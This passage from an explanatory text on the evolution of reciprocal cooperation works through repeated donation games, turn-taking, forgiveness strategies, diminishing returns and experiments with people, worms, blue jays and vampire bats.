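| 1/8 (cousins) | Both help if δ exceeds 0.57 |
| 1/4 (half-brothers) | Both help if δ exceeds 0.45 |
| 1/2 (full brothers) | The first always helps, the second never does |
| Above 2/3 | Both always help |

A brother's gain of 3 counts as 1.5 to each agent. The first agent loses only 1 by helping, so it does better to help in any single round, whatever its brother does. The second agent would lose 2 by helping, and it receives its brother's help anyway, so it has no reason to return it. As a result, the agent that loses less by helping ends up with less, losing 1 each round while the other gains 3.

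The same split appeared in simulations of agents living on islands, where more migration made neighbours less closely related. At intermediate relatedness, most agents with low costs relative to the benefit they gave always cooperated, and most with high costs always defected.

This result depends heavily on which punishments the agents can use. The analysis assumes that an agent always cooperates if helping is its best move in a single round, and the simulated agents could choose only among always-cooperate, always-defect and grim trigger. Punishing for one round would work much better. If the two brothers in the example both play win-stay lose-shift, the second brother gains 0.5 by cheating but loses 2 in the next round. The first brother loses 0.5 by also defecting in that next round, but cooperation then resumes, which is worth 2.5 to it in the round after. Neither gains by departing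 from the rule once δ reaches 1/4, well below the threshold for unrelated partners. So although kinship weakens the threat to stop helping for good, it need not prevent reciprocity between agents that can withhold help briefly.

A related split can arise even when the agents have the same costs. In *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, Marshall uses Axelrod's payoffs to consider relatives after a round in which one helped and the other did not. At intermediate relatedness, selection tends to fix cooperation in one of these two positions and defection in the other, because with those payoffs two acts of help are worth less together than separately.

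### Whose turn is it?

Many acts of help are possible only when one agent is in trouble and the other can do something about it. If chance determines who is in which position, an agent may have to help several times before it receives any help, even in a good relationship.

With a fair draw, the threshold for δ in the running example rises from 1/3 to 1/2, partly because there is only one act per round instead of two. A biased draw raises the threshold further for the agent that acts more often. If it has to act in 60% of rounds, it needs δ of at least 0.625. At 75%, it loses 1 in three rounds out of four and receives 3 in the other, for an average gain of zero. Its partner, which acts in only a quarter of rounds, needs δ of only 1/3, but cooperation still fails if the agent that acts more often has nothing to gain from continuing.

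Strict turn-taking removes the luck. An agent that helps now will be the receiver in the next round, if there is one, and the threshold returns to c/b. More generally, let s be the probability that the other agent acts next. Helping is then worthwhile if

δ ≥ c/[c + s(b − c)].

For b = 3 and c = 1, this gives 1/3 when the agents strictly alternate, 1/2 when a coin toss decides who acts each time, and 2/3 when the same agent acts again three times out of four. Reciprocity can therefore be hard to sustain even when two agents share the work equally in the long run, if each tends to act many times in a row.

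Simulations gave similar results. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, varied this switching probability in an evolving population. Much the same strategies sustained cooperation whether turns were regular or irregular, but mutual cooperation was most likely to evolve when players alternated regularly.

### One mistake, two different outcomes

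Turn-taking looks like a small change to the donation game. Sigmund (1998) points out in *The Social Life of Automata* that two agents that swap roles over two rounds face the same four possible payoffs as before. *Is the repeated prisoner's dilemma a good model of reciprocal altruism* likewise finds that a version with sequential moves keeps the essential qualitative properties of Axelrod and Hamilton's model.

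If nobody makes mistakes, the resemblance is very close. Park and colleagues looked for memory-one strategies that cooperate fully with their own copies and against which no other strategy earns more. In endless games, exactly the same conditions identify these strategies whether the players move together or in turn. For b = 3 and c = 1, a player must always cooperate after mutual cooperation. After being exploited, it may cooperate with a probability no higher than either of two limits:

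- 1 minus half its probability of cooperating after mutual defection
- 1 minus a third of its probability of cooperating after it has exploited its partner

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift all qualify. Always-cooperate does not.

Turn-taking makes such strategies easier to check, because a player facing a memory-one opponent loses nothing by ignoring its own last move and responding only to the opponent's. Finding out whether any strategy can do better then requires trying only four: always-defect, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and the reverse of tit-for-tat.

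Mistakes affect tit-for-tat players differently in simultaneous and turn-taking games. Suppose two such players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by accident. In simultaneous play, they then take turns defecting, as described earlier. In turn-taking, B sees the defection before moving and defects, A copies B, and neither helps again until one of them makes another mistake.

The table shows what happens after one accidental defection when both players use the same strategy, and gives their average payoff per round until the next mistake. A round is one move by each player. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) describes a strategy called Forgiver, which answers a defection by defecting once, then cooperates again even if its partner has defected a second time.

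| Strategy | Simultaneous play | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting (1) | Both keep defecting (0) |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperation soon resumes (2) | Someone helps on every third move (0.67) |
| Forgiver | They take turns defecting (1) | Cooperation soon resumes (2) |

Win-stay lose-shift needs both players to switch back to cooperation together, which they cannot do when they take turns. Forgiver has trouble in simultaneous play instead, because its single retaliation arrives just as the offender returns to cooperation and starts a new round of retaliation.

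Tit-for-tat does better over a long game than its zero suggests. In turn-taking, a second mistake restores full cooperation, because the other player also copies an accidental act of help. In simultaneous play, Sigmund notes, a second mistake can just as well lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. Over a long game with occasional mistakes, both versions average about half the payoff of full cooperation. This fits a more general result in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, where Sigmund and Nowak (1994) report that strategies that respond only to the other player's last move earn the same overall payoff in both games, though the sequence of moves can differ.

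Zagorsky and colleagues calculated what each strategy earns in turn-taking games with a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of c = 1, where each player makes 100 moves and one move in twenty goes wrong. Two Forgivers earn 174.8 each, two tit-for-tat players 104.5 each, and two win-stay lose-shift players 106.5 each. The researchers then ran competitions among all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can follow, starting from many random mixtures. In 77% of cases the population settled into a cooperative mixture that was 83% Forgiver. Another 18% ended with grim trigger and 5% with constant defection. More starting mixtures led to the equilibrium containing Forgiver when help was more valuable, rising from a third with b = 2 to 93% with b = 5.

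### Why forgiveness has to be uncertain

Forgiver did well among those 26 strategies, but it can be exploited. Tit-for-tat earns 178.1 against Forgiver, slightly more than Forgiver earns against itself. The difference arises when a Forgiver defects by accident. Its partner retaliates, and Forgiver answers with one defection of its own. Forgiver then cooperates on its next move whatever its partner does, so the partner can defect once more and save c at no risk. Tit-for-tat does this, while a second Forgiver would already be cooperating again.

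The remedy is to forgive with some probability. Suppose your partner plays a memory-one strategy that always returns help, has just defected by accident, and will cooperate after mutual defection with probability x. Retaliating saves you 1, but with probability 1 − x your partner then withholds help worth 3. The saving equals the expected loss when x = 2/3. If x is higher, the saving is larger and a more retaliatory strategy such as tit-for-tat can do better, while if x is lower, the expected loss is larger and always-cooperate does better.

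Park and colleagues derive the exact conditions for cooperative strategies of this kind when mistakes happen at a rate ε. Such strategies exist only if ε is below (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third in the running example. They must always return help and, when 2% of moves are mistakes, must also cooperate about 65% of the time after mutual defection. After being exploited, they can cooperate at any rate from zero, as in a strategy that Park and colleagues call Stochastic Firm-but-Fair, to about 65%, as in generous tit-for-tat.

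The balancing that makes these strategies hard to exploit also allows others to replace them slowly. A player that always retaliates and one that never does earn the same against them, so either can spread by chance. When players take turns and sometimes make mistakes, no cooperative memory-one strategy is evolutionarily stable. Win-stay lose-shift is stable in simultaneous play if the benefit b is large enough relative to the cost c and mistakes are rare. In Sigmund and Nowak's alternating games from 1994, evolution tended towards generous tit-for-tat, and win-stay lose-shift could succeed only with a longer memory.

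Park and colleagues simulated evolving populations of 100 players and found almost identical cooperation with simultaneous and alternating moves when players made no mistakes. When 2% of moves were mistakes, simultaneous play led to more cooperation, and the gap was widest at intermediate benefits and error rates. They also tested strategies that remember two rounds. Many of these were evolutionarily stable in simultaneous play, including several with high cooperation rates, whereas always-defect was the only strategy that was stable across a wide range of conditions in alternating play. The populations still cooperated about equally often in both games. In a finite population every strategy is eventually replaced, so the amount of cooperation also depends on how quickly cooperative strategies return.

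### When only one partner can make peace

Turn-taking gives both agents regular chances to restart cooperation, but in some relationships only one agent has that chance. Rieskamp and Todd (2006), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Strategies for Asymmetric Social Interactions*, studied this with the investment game. Each player starts a round with 10 points. Player A can invest any number of its points, the investment is tripled, and player B decides how much of the tripled amount to return. If A invests nothing, B has nothing to return, so only A can restart cooperation.

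In a single round, B does best by keeping everything, so A should invest nothing. People often behave differently. In an experiment by Berg and colleagues that Rieskamp and Todd describe, players in A's position sent an average of $5.20 out of $10, and those in B's position returned $4.70. Only two of the 32 investors sent nothing.

Repetition gives B a reason to return something. Suppose A invests everything in each round until B fails to return an agreed fraction of the 30 points. If B keeps that fraction, B gains it once but loses the rest of the 30 points in every later round. B will therefore return the agreed fraction as long as it is no larger than δ. An equal split, in which B returns two thirds, needs δ of at least 2/3. Rieskamp and Todd used δ = 0.99, which makes almost any division possible.

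The simulations used 100 agents, each with one rule for playing A and another for playing B. Over 1,000 generations, agents with higher payoffs passed on their rules, with some mixing and mutation. In the first study, rules had at most two internal states. Out of 100 runs, 81 ended with no investment and no returns. The other 19 ended with full investment, but A finished each round with 12 points and B with 28. A's usual rule was to invest everything until one return fell below about a third, then stop for good.

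Both features follow from B's position. If B cheats, it cannot make amends until A invests again, so forgiving B exposes A to a second loss. An A that accepts small returns can cooperate with more kinds of partner than one that holds out for a fairer share. It therefore earns more on average, and the demand for an equal split disappears.

The comparison with a symmetric game is harder to interpret. Under the same procedure, the prisoner's dilemma produced no cooperation in any of 100 runs, but this may be due to Rieskamp and Todd's payoffs rather than the lack of inequality. Those payoffs (T = 40, R = 20, P = 10, S = 0) were unusually unfavorable to reciprocity. Axelrod's condition for tit-for-tat to resist alternating defection, δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), requires δ ≥ 1 here, so tit-for-tat fails even at δ = 0.99.

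The gap also disappeared when agents could use more complex rules. With up to four internal states, 29 of 100 runs of the investment game and 26 of 100 runs of the prisoner's dilemma reached full or nearly full cooperation. The extra states helped only in the symmetric game, where agents could use them to exploit naive partners and to re-establish cooperation.

In a third study, Rieskamp and Todd looked for the cause of the original difference. They first made the investment game's moves simultaneous and limited each player to two options. Cooperation still evolved in 14 of 100 runs, and the difference from 19 could easily be due to chance. They then made the payoffs rank in the same order for both players, and cooperation disappeared.

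They attribute this to the asymmetry, which is correct but incomplete, because the last change also gave A a new temptation. Before the change, A earned 12 by investing with a partner that made a return, and 10 by not investing. Afterwards, A could earn 40 by holding back. An unequal schedule may thus help cooperation begin if it leaves only one partner with a reason to cheat, though in this game that partner took nearly all the gains.

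### Worms that trade eggs

The marine worm *Ophryotrocha diadema* is both male and female but can't fertilise its own eggs, so partners take turns. One lays a clutch, the other fertilises it, and about two days later they usually swap. According to *Egg-trading worms start reciprocation with caution, respond with confidence* (Lorenzi, Schleicherová and colleagues, 2021), a clutch of about 25 eggs can take up to 38% of a worm's bodily resources, while producing sperm takes a negligible amount. A worm could therefore cheat by fertilising its partner's eggs and never laying its own, so whichever worm lays first in a new pair takes a risk.

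In earlier work that Lorenzi and colleagues cite, some mature worms withheld their eggs altogether and lived 70% longer. In terms of the donation game, the egg-layer's c is high, its partner's k is almost zero, and the roles alternate.

Lorenzi and colleagues set up 144 pairs of worms and checked them daily for three weeks. They used body size to vary what a worm could expect in return, because larger worms lay larger clutches. Each pair had one focal worm, either large (18 body segments) or small (14), and a partner of the same or the other size. The focal worms came from a strain with yellow eggs and their partners from one with white eggs, so the researchers could tell which worm had laid each clutch.

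Large worms laid their first clutch after 2.9 days on average with a large partner, and after 4.5 days with a small one. They also laid more eggs in total with large partners. Worms that responded to a partner's clutch laid first clutches about twice as large as those of worms that went first, though this caution in going first was clear only among large worms. As the exchange continued, worms gave more eggs to partners that gave more.

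Small worms also bore some of the burden in unequal pairs. They laid more eggs with a large partner than with a small one and grew less, lengthening by 29% over the three weeks, compared with 46% for small worms in equal pairs.

Lorenzi and colleagues argue that these adjustments support reciprocity over pseudo-reciprocity, in which a worm would lay for its own benefit and make similar decisions whatever its partner's quality. The link between eggs given and eggs received is good evidence for that view. The evidence from the small first clutches is a little weaker because the worms themselves determined which laid first. Worms that lay early may differ from those that wait, although the analysis accounted for the number of days before the first clutch. The experiment also included small partners with less to offer but no deliberate cheats.

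Handing over eggs in batches limits how many a worm can lose to a cheat. A worm can lay 12 to 18 clutches in the first two months of its reproductive life. If it handed over all those eggs at once, a cheat could fertilise them and leave. By laying one clutch and waiting for its partner to return the favour, the worm risks only between a twelfth and an eighteenth of them, and halving the first clutch halves the possible loss.

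Smaller batches can also make honest exchange worthwhile in a relationship that would otherwise be too short. Halving a batch halves both c and b, so the threshold c/b stays the same. But if the worms exchange the smaller batches twice as often, the relationship has less time to end between exchanges. If the risk of separation is constant, a pair with a 1/4 chance of lasting until the next full exchange has a 1/2 chance of lasting half as long. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3, so honest exchange is worthwhile for this pair only with the smaller batches.

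A small opening offer also makes it easier for reciprocity to spread when it is rare. In the donation game, if tit-for-tat players exchange half-sized help in the first round and full-sized help afterwards, they lose only half as much to each constant defector. The population share they need to outperform defectors also halves, from a half to a quarter at δ = 0.5. This protects them only against partners that cheat from the start, because a partner that reciprocates the small first offer but not the larger one that follows can still exploit them once.

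## What if each further act of help to the same partner is worth less?

So far, an act of help has kept its value however often the same two agents exchanged it. Now suppose that the repetition factor r is below 1, so each act with the same partner is worth only r times the one before. The two agents can't restore the full rewards by switching partners. The harm from this decline depends mostly on whether the cost of helping falls too. If the cost falls in step with the benefit, reciprocity needs a somewhat longer relationship, but if the cost stays the same, a long relationship can be worse than a short one.

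The table shows three schedules that start from b = 3 and c = 1, with r = 0.8. Each cell gives the benefit and then the cost of an act. The thresholds below come from the standard model (the repeated donation game), not from experiments.

| Schedule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and cost both shrink | 3 / 1 | 2.40 / 0.80 | 1.54 / 0.51 | 0.98 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.13 |
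| Benefit falls towards a floor of 1.5 | 3 / 1 | 2.70 / 1 | 2.27 / 1 | 1.99 / 1 | 1.70 / 1 |
| Only the benefit shrinks | 3 / 1 | 2.40 / 1 | 1.54 / 1 | 0.98 / 1 | 0.40 / 1 |

### Cost and benefit shrink together

By the time a returned act would arrive, it is worth only r times as much as the current one. The calculation for tit-for-tat against a constant defector changes in one place:

1. Two tit-for-tat players earn b − c in the first round, r(b − c) in the second if there is one, r²(b − c) in the third, and so on. The expected total is (b − c)/(1 − δr).
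2. The constant defector still collects b once and nothing afterwards.
3. Tit-for-tat does at least as well when (b − c)/(1 − δr) ≥ b, which rearranges to δr ≥ c/b.

The decline therefore acts like a lower chance of meeting again. With r = 0.8, the continuation probability δ must be at least 0.42 instead of 0.33, so the average relationship must last 1.7 rounds instead of 1.5. The condition is the same in every later round because the cost and the forfeited benefit have shrunk by the same factor. If r is below c/b, which is one third here, no relationship is long enough to sustain cooperation.

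Diminishing returns hinder the initial spread of reciprocal cooperation more than its persistence once established. At δ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, tit-for-tat must make up 19% of the population to outperform constant defection, three and a half times the share it needs at constant returns. Tit-for-tat still loses as much by helping a defector in the first round, but it gains less from the later rounds of cooperation that would make up for that loss.

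### The benefit falls, but stays above the cost

The benefit of each further act of help may fall but still stay above the cost. Suppose the cost, c, stays at 1 while the benefit, b, starts at 3 and approaches a floor, f, of 1.5. Late in the relationship, the agents in effect play a donation game with b = 1.5, so cooperation survives there only if δ is at least c/f, or two thirds. Cooperation is easier to sustain in earlier rounds because the benefit is higher. The starting benefit and the speed of the decline don't affect the threshold.

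This doesn't show up in a comparison with constant defectors. Tit-for-tat already does at least as well as they do at δ = 0.39, because a defector gives up the valuable early rounds of cooperation. At δ = 0.5, two tit-for-tat players earn 3.5 each, while a constant defector facing tit-for-tat earns 3. But from the fifth round on, a player facing tit-for-tat does better to stop helping, because another act would cost 1 for a 50% chance of receiving one worth less than 2.

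If both agents can foresee this, neither expects help once the benefit has fallen too far, so neither has a reason to help in the round before that, or in any earlier round. Above two thirds, this problem disappears, and a longer relationship is always better for the pair.

### The benefit falls and the cost does not

With a constant cost and no floor, the first six acts are worth 3, 2.40, 1.92, 1.54, 1.23 and 0.98. The sixth is worth less than the 1 it costs, so each agent has only five acts worth giving, however long the two stay together. The help an agent receives from its partner can never total more than 15, while its own total cost rises by 1 every round.

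Tit-for-tat has no rule for stopping. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes go on exchanging help at a loss until the relationship ends. Their expected total is the sum of the shrinking benefits minus the sum of the constant costs, so tit-for-tat resists a constant defector only if

b/(1 − δr) − c/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.8, this becomes 2.4δ² − 3.2δ + 1 ≤ 0, which holds from δ = 1/2 to δ = 5/6. In the table, the constant defector always earns 3. The last column shows what the pair would earn if every act kept its full value.

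| δ | Average rounds | Chance of reaching round 6 | Tit-for-tat pair, each | Same pair at constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 1% | 2.75 | 3.33 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 3% | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 17% | 3.48 | 6.67 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 33% | 3.33 | 10.00 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 40% | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 59% | 0.71 | 20.00 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 77% | −7.50 | 40.00 |

A higher δ makes the second, third and fourth exchanges more likely, which rewards cooperation. It also makes the tenth and twentieth more likely, and by then each act of help brings almost no benefit but still lowers the helper's payoff. The first effect is larger up to δ = 0.73, and the second is larger after that. Above δ = 0.91, the two agents would have been better off never helping each other.

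The range of δ over which tit-for-tat can resist constant defection narrows quickly as r falls. If the first act gives the receiver three times what it costs the helper, the range runs from 0.39 to 0.94 at r = 0.9 and shrinks to a single point, δ = 2/3, at r = 0.75. Below that, when each act is worth less than three quarters of the one before, tit-for-tat cannot resist constant defection in a relationship of any length. In general, r has to be at least 4bc/(b + c)².

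Even inside the range, tit-for-tat would rarely get started, because at the most favourable δ it outperforms constant defectors only once it makes up about two thirds of the population.

All this assumes that the benefit of help never recovers once it has fallen. A fed animal gets hungry again, and if the benefit recovers fully between meetings, r is effectively 1. The schedule fits help whose value is permanently used up, such as showing a partner where food is or how to open it.

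### Other rivals

The range from 0.50 to 0.83 comes from testing tit-for-tat against one rival, constant defection. Other rivals do better. At δ = 0.7, for example, a player that plays tit-for-tat for three rounds and then always defects earns 3.96 against tit-for-tat, while a tit-for-tat player would earn 3.48. At any δ, a player earns more by stopping help in the fifth round than by continuing, because helping in that round lowers its payoff by 1 and can add at most 0.98 later.

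Once such players are common, it pays to stop a round before they do:

| Round in which most players start defecting | What they earn with each other | What a player that starts one round earlier earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.43 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 2.98 | 3.68 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0 | – |

Cooperation unravels backwards because agents profit by stopping their help earlier and earlier, until nobody helps and everyone earns nothing. Axelrod prevented this in his second tournament by making the ending random. That does not work here, because agents can work out when helping will stop being worthwhile even if they don't know when their interaction will end.

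An agent can take advantage of tit-for-tat without counting. If it can sense how much it has just received, it could stop when the amount gets low. Even a memory-one player, which can't keep count, can exploit tit-for-tat by defecting and cooperating in turn. This slows the exchange, so the partner's valuable early acts are spread over more rounds and the worthless late ones may never come. If the benefit falls only when an act takes place, as the definition of r implies, this alternating player earns 3.56 against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.7, slightly more than tit-for-tat's 3.48. If the benefit falls every round, whether or not anyone helps, the alternating player earns only 3.00 and tit-for-tat is safe from it.

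Mistakes can be useful under this schedule, although they did much damage in the simulations described earlier. Suppose two players use grim trigger, and each fails to help by mistake in one round out of twenty. The first mistake ends their cooperation permanently. At δ = 0.9 they earn 3.08 each on average, compared with 0.71 if they never made mistakes. They also earn more than a constant defector would get playing against one of them (2.85). A forgiving strategy would resume cooperation and go back to losing points, because forgiveness helps only if there is still something to gain from the partner.

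In prisoner's dilemmas of known length, perfect backward reasoning predicts defection from the first round, whatever the payoffs. But Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that the parameters of the repeated game significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start, and that longer games produced more cooperation. They attribute the effect of length to something other than the usual explanation, which is that people find it harder to reason back through more rounds. If people treat a limited number of worthwhile acts like a fixed number of rounds, they should also begin by cooperating when the benefit of each further act falls, and cooperate more when it falls slowly. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments did not include such a schedule.

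### Rising and falling stakes between people

The condition δr ≥ c/b also applies when the stakes grow. If they grow by a quarter each round, r is 1.25, and cooperation can last at δ = 0.3, which would be too low if the stakes stayed constant. This is because the gain from defecting now is small compared with the value of future cooperation. Once the stakes level off, the agents again need δ ≥ c/b.

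*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) shows how people respond when the stakes shrink or grow between two rounds. In the experiment, 110 students each played 20 two-round games, always with a new partner. In each round, a player could either keep x points or give the partner 3x. Apart from the x points that a player starts with, this is a donation game with the same ratio of benefit to cost as the running example. The x values for the two rounds always added up to 10, but the computer varied the split at random. When x was smaller in the second round, the cost and benefit of helping shrank together.

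| x in round 1 and round 2 | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 2 | Average points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 7 and 3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 6 and 4 | 24% | 22% | 29.2 |
| 5 and 5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 4 and 6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 3 and 7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 1 and 9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

A pair could earn from 20 points, if both always kept their points, to 60, if both always gave them. Pairs did badly when the stakes fell between rounds. When the stakes were 6 points and then 4, only 24% of players cooperated in the first round, compared with 55% when they were 4 and then 6. Pairs earned most when the stakes in the second round were 1.5 to 2 times those in the first.

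Part of this is that people give more readily when they have less to lose by giving. In the second and final round, cooperation rose from 8% with nine points at stake to 38% with one. But the prospect of a valuable second round also mattered, as comparing rounds of the same size shows. When a round was worth 4 points, 55% cooperated if a larger round was still to come, but only 22% if it was the last.

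Rising stakes also give people a reason to cooperate first and cheat later, which is why the steepest increase produced almost the lowest earnings. In the games with something at stake in both rounds, 232 pairs began with mutual cooperation, and only 26 of them kept it up in the second round. A partner gives up little by cooperating in a small opening round, so doing so is weak evidence of what they will do when more is at stake.

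This evidence comes from people, so it applies only indirectly to simple agents. Agents that care only about their own points should defect in both rounds of such a game, however the stakes are split. Andreoni and Samuelson explain their results by assuming that some people like to cooperate when they think their partner will probably do the same. An evolved agent would need a similar disposition for changes in the split to affect its behaviour.

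People do not start out knowing that rising stakes work better. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, repeated the game but asked both players how to split the stakes between the two rounds, then used one of their answers. In the first six games, on average, 61% of players preferred a larger first round and 36% a larger second. In the last six of the 20 games, 36% preferred a larger first round and 54% a larger second. In a separate session of 40 games, the share preferring a larger second round rose from 45% to 64%.

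The best split was the same as before, but it now brought higher earnings. Over the last ten games, pairs with a balanced split, meaning 40% to 60% of the stakes in the second round, earned about 19% more when players had chosen the split themselves. Cooperative people may have been more likely to ask for balanced splits, and their partners may have taken the choice as a sign that they would cooperate. Andreoni and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In later games, players were especially likely to cooperate when they and their partner had chosen different balanced splits and the partner's was used.

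### When small beginnings help

In a longer relationship, partners can raise the stakes themselves. In a strategy called raise-the-stakes, a player gives very little at first and gives more only if the partner matches it. *The development of cooperative relationships* tested whether people behave this way by letting them choose how much money to give a partner, who received double that amount. Donations increased over the rounds, both when the partner was a stooge who returned the same amount and when the partner was free to choose. People also tended to match changes in what their partner gave.

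Vampire bats do something similar, though with two kinds of help. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) introduced unfamiliar females to one another and followed them for 15 months. Some pairs began by grooming each other and moved on to sharing regurgitated food, a greater sacrifice. Carter and colleagues interpret this selective escalation as support for raising the stakes. It also shows that partners need not keep repeating one act. If the benefit of grooming the same partner falls, the pair may be able to switch to something more valuable, which the schedules above do not allow.

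Gradual increases can help even when nobody is tempted to cheat. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied groups whose success depended on the member who contributed least. Groups coordinated best on a high required contribution when the requirement had risen slowly. Each member did best by contributing as long as everyone else did, so the gain came from greater confidence in the others rather than less temptation to cheat.

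But partners who start small exchange less than they could in their first rounds. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) measured this in *Building trust*, using a repeated game in which a sender decides how far to trust a receiver, who either returns the trust or keeps the gains. In the basic version, a sender who did not trust the receiver earned 24 points a round. The lowest level of trust risked 4 of these points for a possible gain of 8, while the highest risked all 24 for a possible gain of 32. A second version removed the low and medium levels, so senders had to trust fully or not at all.

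Kartal and colleagues compared the two versions under four sets of conditions, using computerised receivers to vary how trustworthy partners were. The option of smaller steps raised joint earnings in only one. In that case, some receivers always kept the gains and trusting brought the sender a relatively low return, so many senders without a cautious option didn't trust at all. In the other three, most senders were willing to trust fully from the start, and the smaller steps either made no difference or reduced joint earnings.

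Kartal and colleagues also explain why gradual increases generally fail in games of known length. Fewer rounds remain after each exchange, so the incentive to raise the stakes shrinks just when it is needed. They cite an earlier experiment with employers and workers in which successful relationships had high wages and high effort from the beginning, rather than building up to them gradually. A falling benefit with a constant cost should create the same difficulty, because the future is worth less after each exchange even if the relationship could last. Such agents have only a few acts worth giving, and starting cautiously uses some of them up.

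### Shrinking markets

Two rounds are too few to show how cooperation develops under a steady decline. The duopoly experiment in *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets* (2009) comes closer to showing this. Pairs of firms set prices, and each could keep its price high, which benefited both, or undercut the other and take its customers. Demand grew at a constant rate in one treatment and followed the same path in reverse in the other.

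The profits from collusion and from undercutting both depend on demand, so this case resembles the schedule in which cost and benefit shrink together. The usual theory gives the same prediction as δr ≥ c/b. Collusion should be harder in a shrinking market, because a firm that undercuts its rival gains a lot now and gives up only small future profits. In the experiment, however, firms colluded significantly more when demand shrank than when it grew. *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets* conjectures that the prospect of rapidly declining profits discouraged firms from undercutting.

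This result is difficult to reconcile with the formula and with the two-round experiment, in which falling stakes reduced early cooperation. The formula may still be right about the incentives, because it gives only the point at which cooperation becomes possible for agents that respond correctly to their payoffs, not how often they will cooperate above that point. Firms in a shrinking market may also have felt they had to agree quickly, while there was still something to share, whereas those in a growing market could put up with early conflict. An agent that evolves or learns under a falling schedule need not share that urgency, so the theoretical prediction may suit simple agents better than people.

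### Blue jays that had to wait for their food

A reward of the same size can be worth less because it comes later. An animal that strongly prefers immediate food gives full weight to what it gives up by helping now, but less to its partner's response in the next round. If food in the next round is worth only a fraction of food now, that fraction enters the calculation in the same place as r, and cooperation requires the fraction multiplied by δ to be at least c/b.

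Impatience might explain why the blue jays described earlier failed to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002) tested this idea in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They cite research suggesting that the first second of delay can cut the value of food to an animal by up to half.

The researchers put 16 jays into eight pairs. One bird in each pair, the subject, chose freely between two perches, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The other was a stooge that could see only one signal light and had to hop to the perch beside it, so the experimenters controlled its moves. The subject received four food pellets if both cooperated, six if it defected alone, none if it cooperated alone, and two if both defected. The subject therefore gave up two pellets by cooperating and gained four when the stooge cooperated, so the threshold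 was one half.

The pellets dropped into a transparent box with a flap at the bottom. In half of the treatments, the flap opened after every play. In the other half, it opened only after every fourth play, so the bird could see its food accumulate but couldn't eat it until then. The stooge either played tit-for-tat or always defected, and every pair went through all four combinations. The researchers first used other payoffs to get the subjects cooperating, then switched to the prisoner's dilemma and followed them for 1,000 free choices.

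Cooperation stayed high and stable only when the stooge played tit-for-tat and the food accumulated. When the stooge always defected, cooperation fell towards zero whether or not the food accumulated. When the stooge played tit-for-tat but the food came immediately, cooperation declined on average, although three of the eight birds kept cooperating.

The payoffs suggest why accumulation worked. When the flap opened after each play, defecting always produced two more pellets than cooperating would have. Over four plays against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earned 16 pellets, while mutual defection earned only eight. Delaying the food from the first three plays removed the advantage of taking two extra pellets immediately. The experiment shows that a partner's reciprocity is not enough to sustain cooperation if its rewards arrive too late to influence choices, even when hundreds of rounds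 remain.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether jays reciprocate. The stooge had no choice and received two pellets in every play, so the experiment tested how a bird responds to a reciprocating partner, not whether two birds would keep each other cooperating. The subjects did not play tit-for-tat themselves, since they cooperated again about half of the time after cooperating with a stooge that defected. Stevens and Hauser (2004) stress that the jays cooperated only in specialised circumstances and showed no evidence of strategies like tit-for-tat. Stephens and colleagues likewise describe the conditions needed to stabilise cooperation as special.

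The jay experiment changed when the food arrived but kept the number of pellets for each outcome the same. The human experiments changed the size of the stakes, but cost and benefit rose and fell together. None of them made each further act less valuable to the same partner while keeping its cost constant, which is the case where the model's prediction is least intuitive. A small change to the game with x and 3x could test that prediction. A player would always give up one point to help, and the partner would receive 3 points the first time, then 2.4, then 1.92. Some pairs would play with δ = 0.7 and others with δ = 0.9. If players keep reciprocating as tit-for-tat does, those in the longer games should earn less than those in the shorter ones. If they notice the falling value, they should stop by about the fifth exchange, and any unravelling would show up as players defecting earlier each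 time they play with a new partner.

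## What if giving more help at once adds less and less benefit?

Help can also lose value within a single round. A bat that has just drunk its fill gains little from another mouthful of blood. These diminishing returns make exchange worthwhile, because an agent with plenty can give what it hardly needs to one that needs it badly. If the helper also shares in the benefit it produces, diminishing returns can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game, in which some agents keep cooperating even though nobody reciprocates.

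### A meal worth more to someone else

The donation game assumes that b is greater than c. Vampire bats show how the difference can arise. They live on blood and sometimes regurgitate part of a meal for a hungry roost-mate. According to *Foraging vampire bats can expect big meals or none at all* (2015), about 7% of 340 adults and 33% of 258 younger bats failed to feed on a given night. Those that do feed drink a lot. One male was still 6 grams heavier when researchers recaptured it three or four hours after first catching it.

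So on most nights, a large roost holds both full and empty bats. Suppose one unit of blood keeps an empty bat alive for 24 hours, each further unit adds half as much time as the one before, and a full bat holds four units. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of diminishing returns.

| Units a full bat gives an empty one | Giver loses | Receiver gains | Pair gains | Threshold for δ |
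|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 21 hours | 0.22 |
| 2 | 9 hours | 36 hours | 27 hours | 0.40 |
| 3 | 21 hours | 42 hours | 21 hours | 0.67 |
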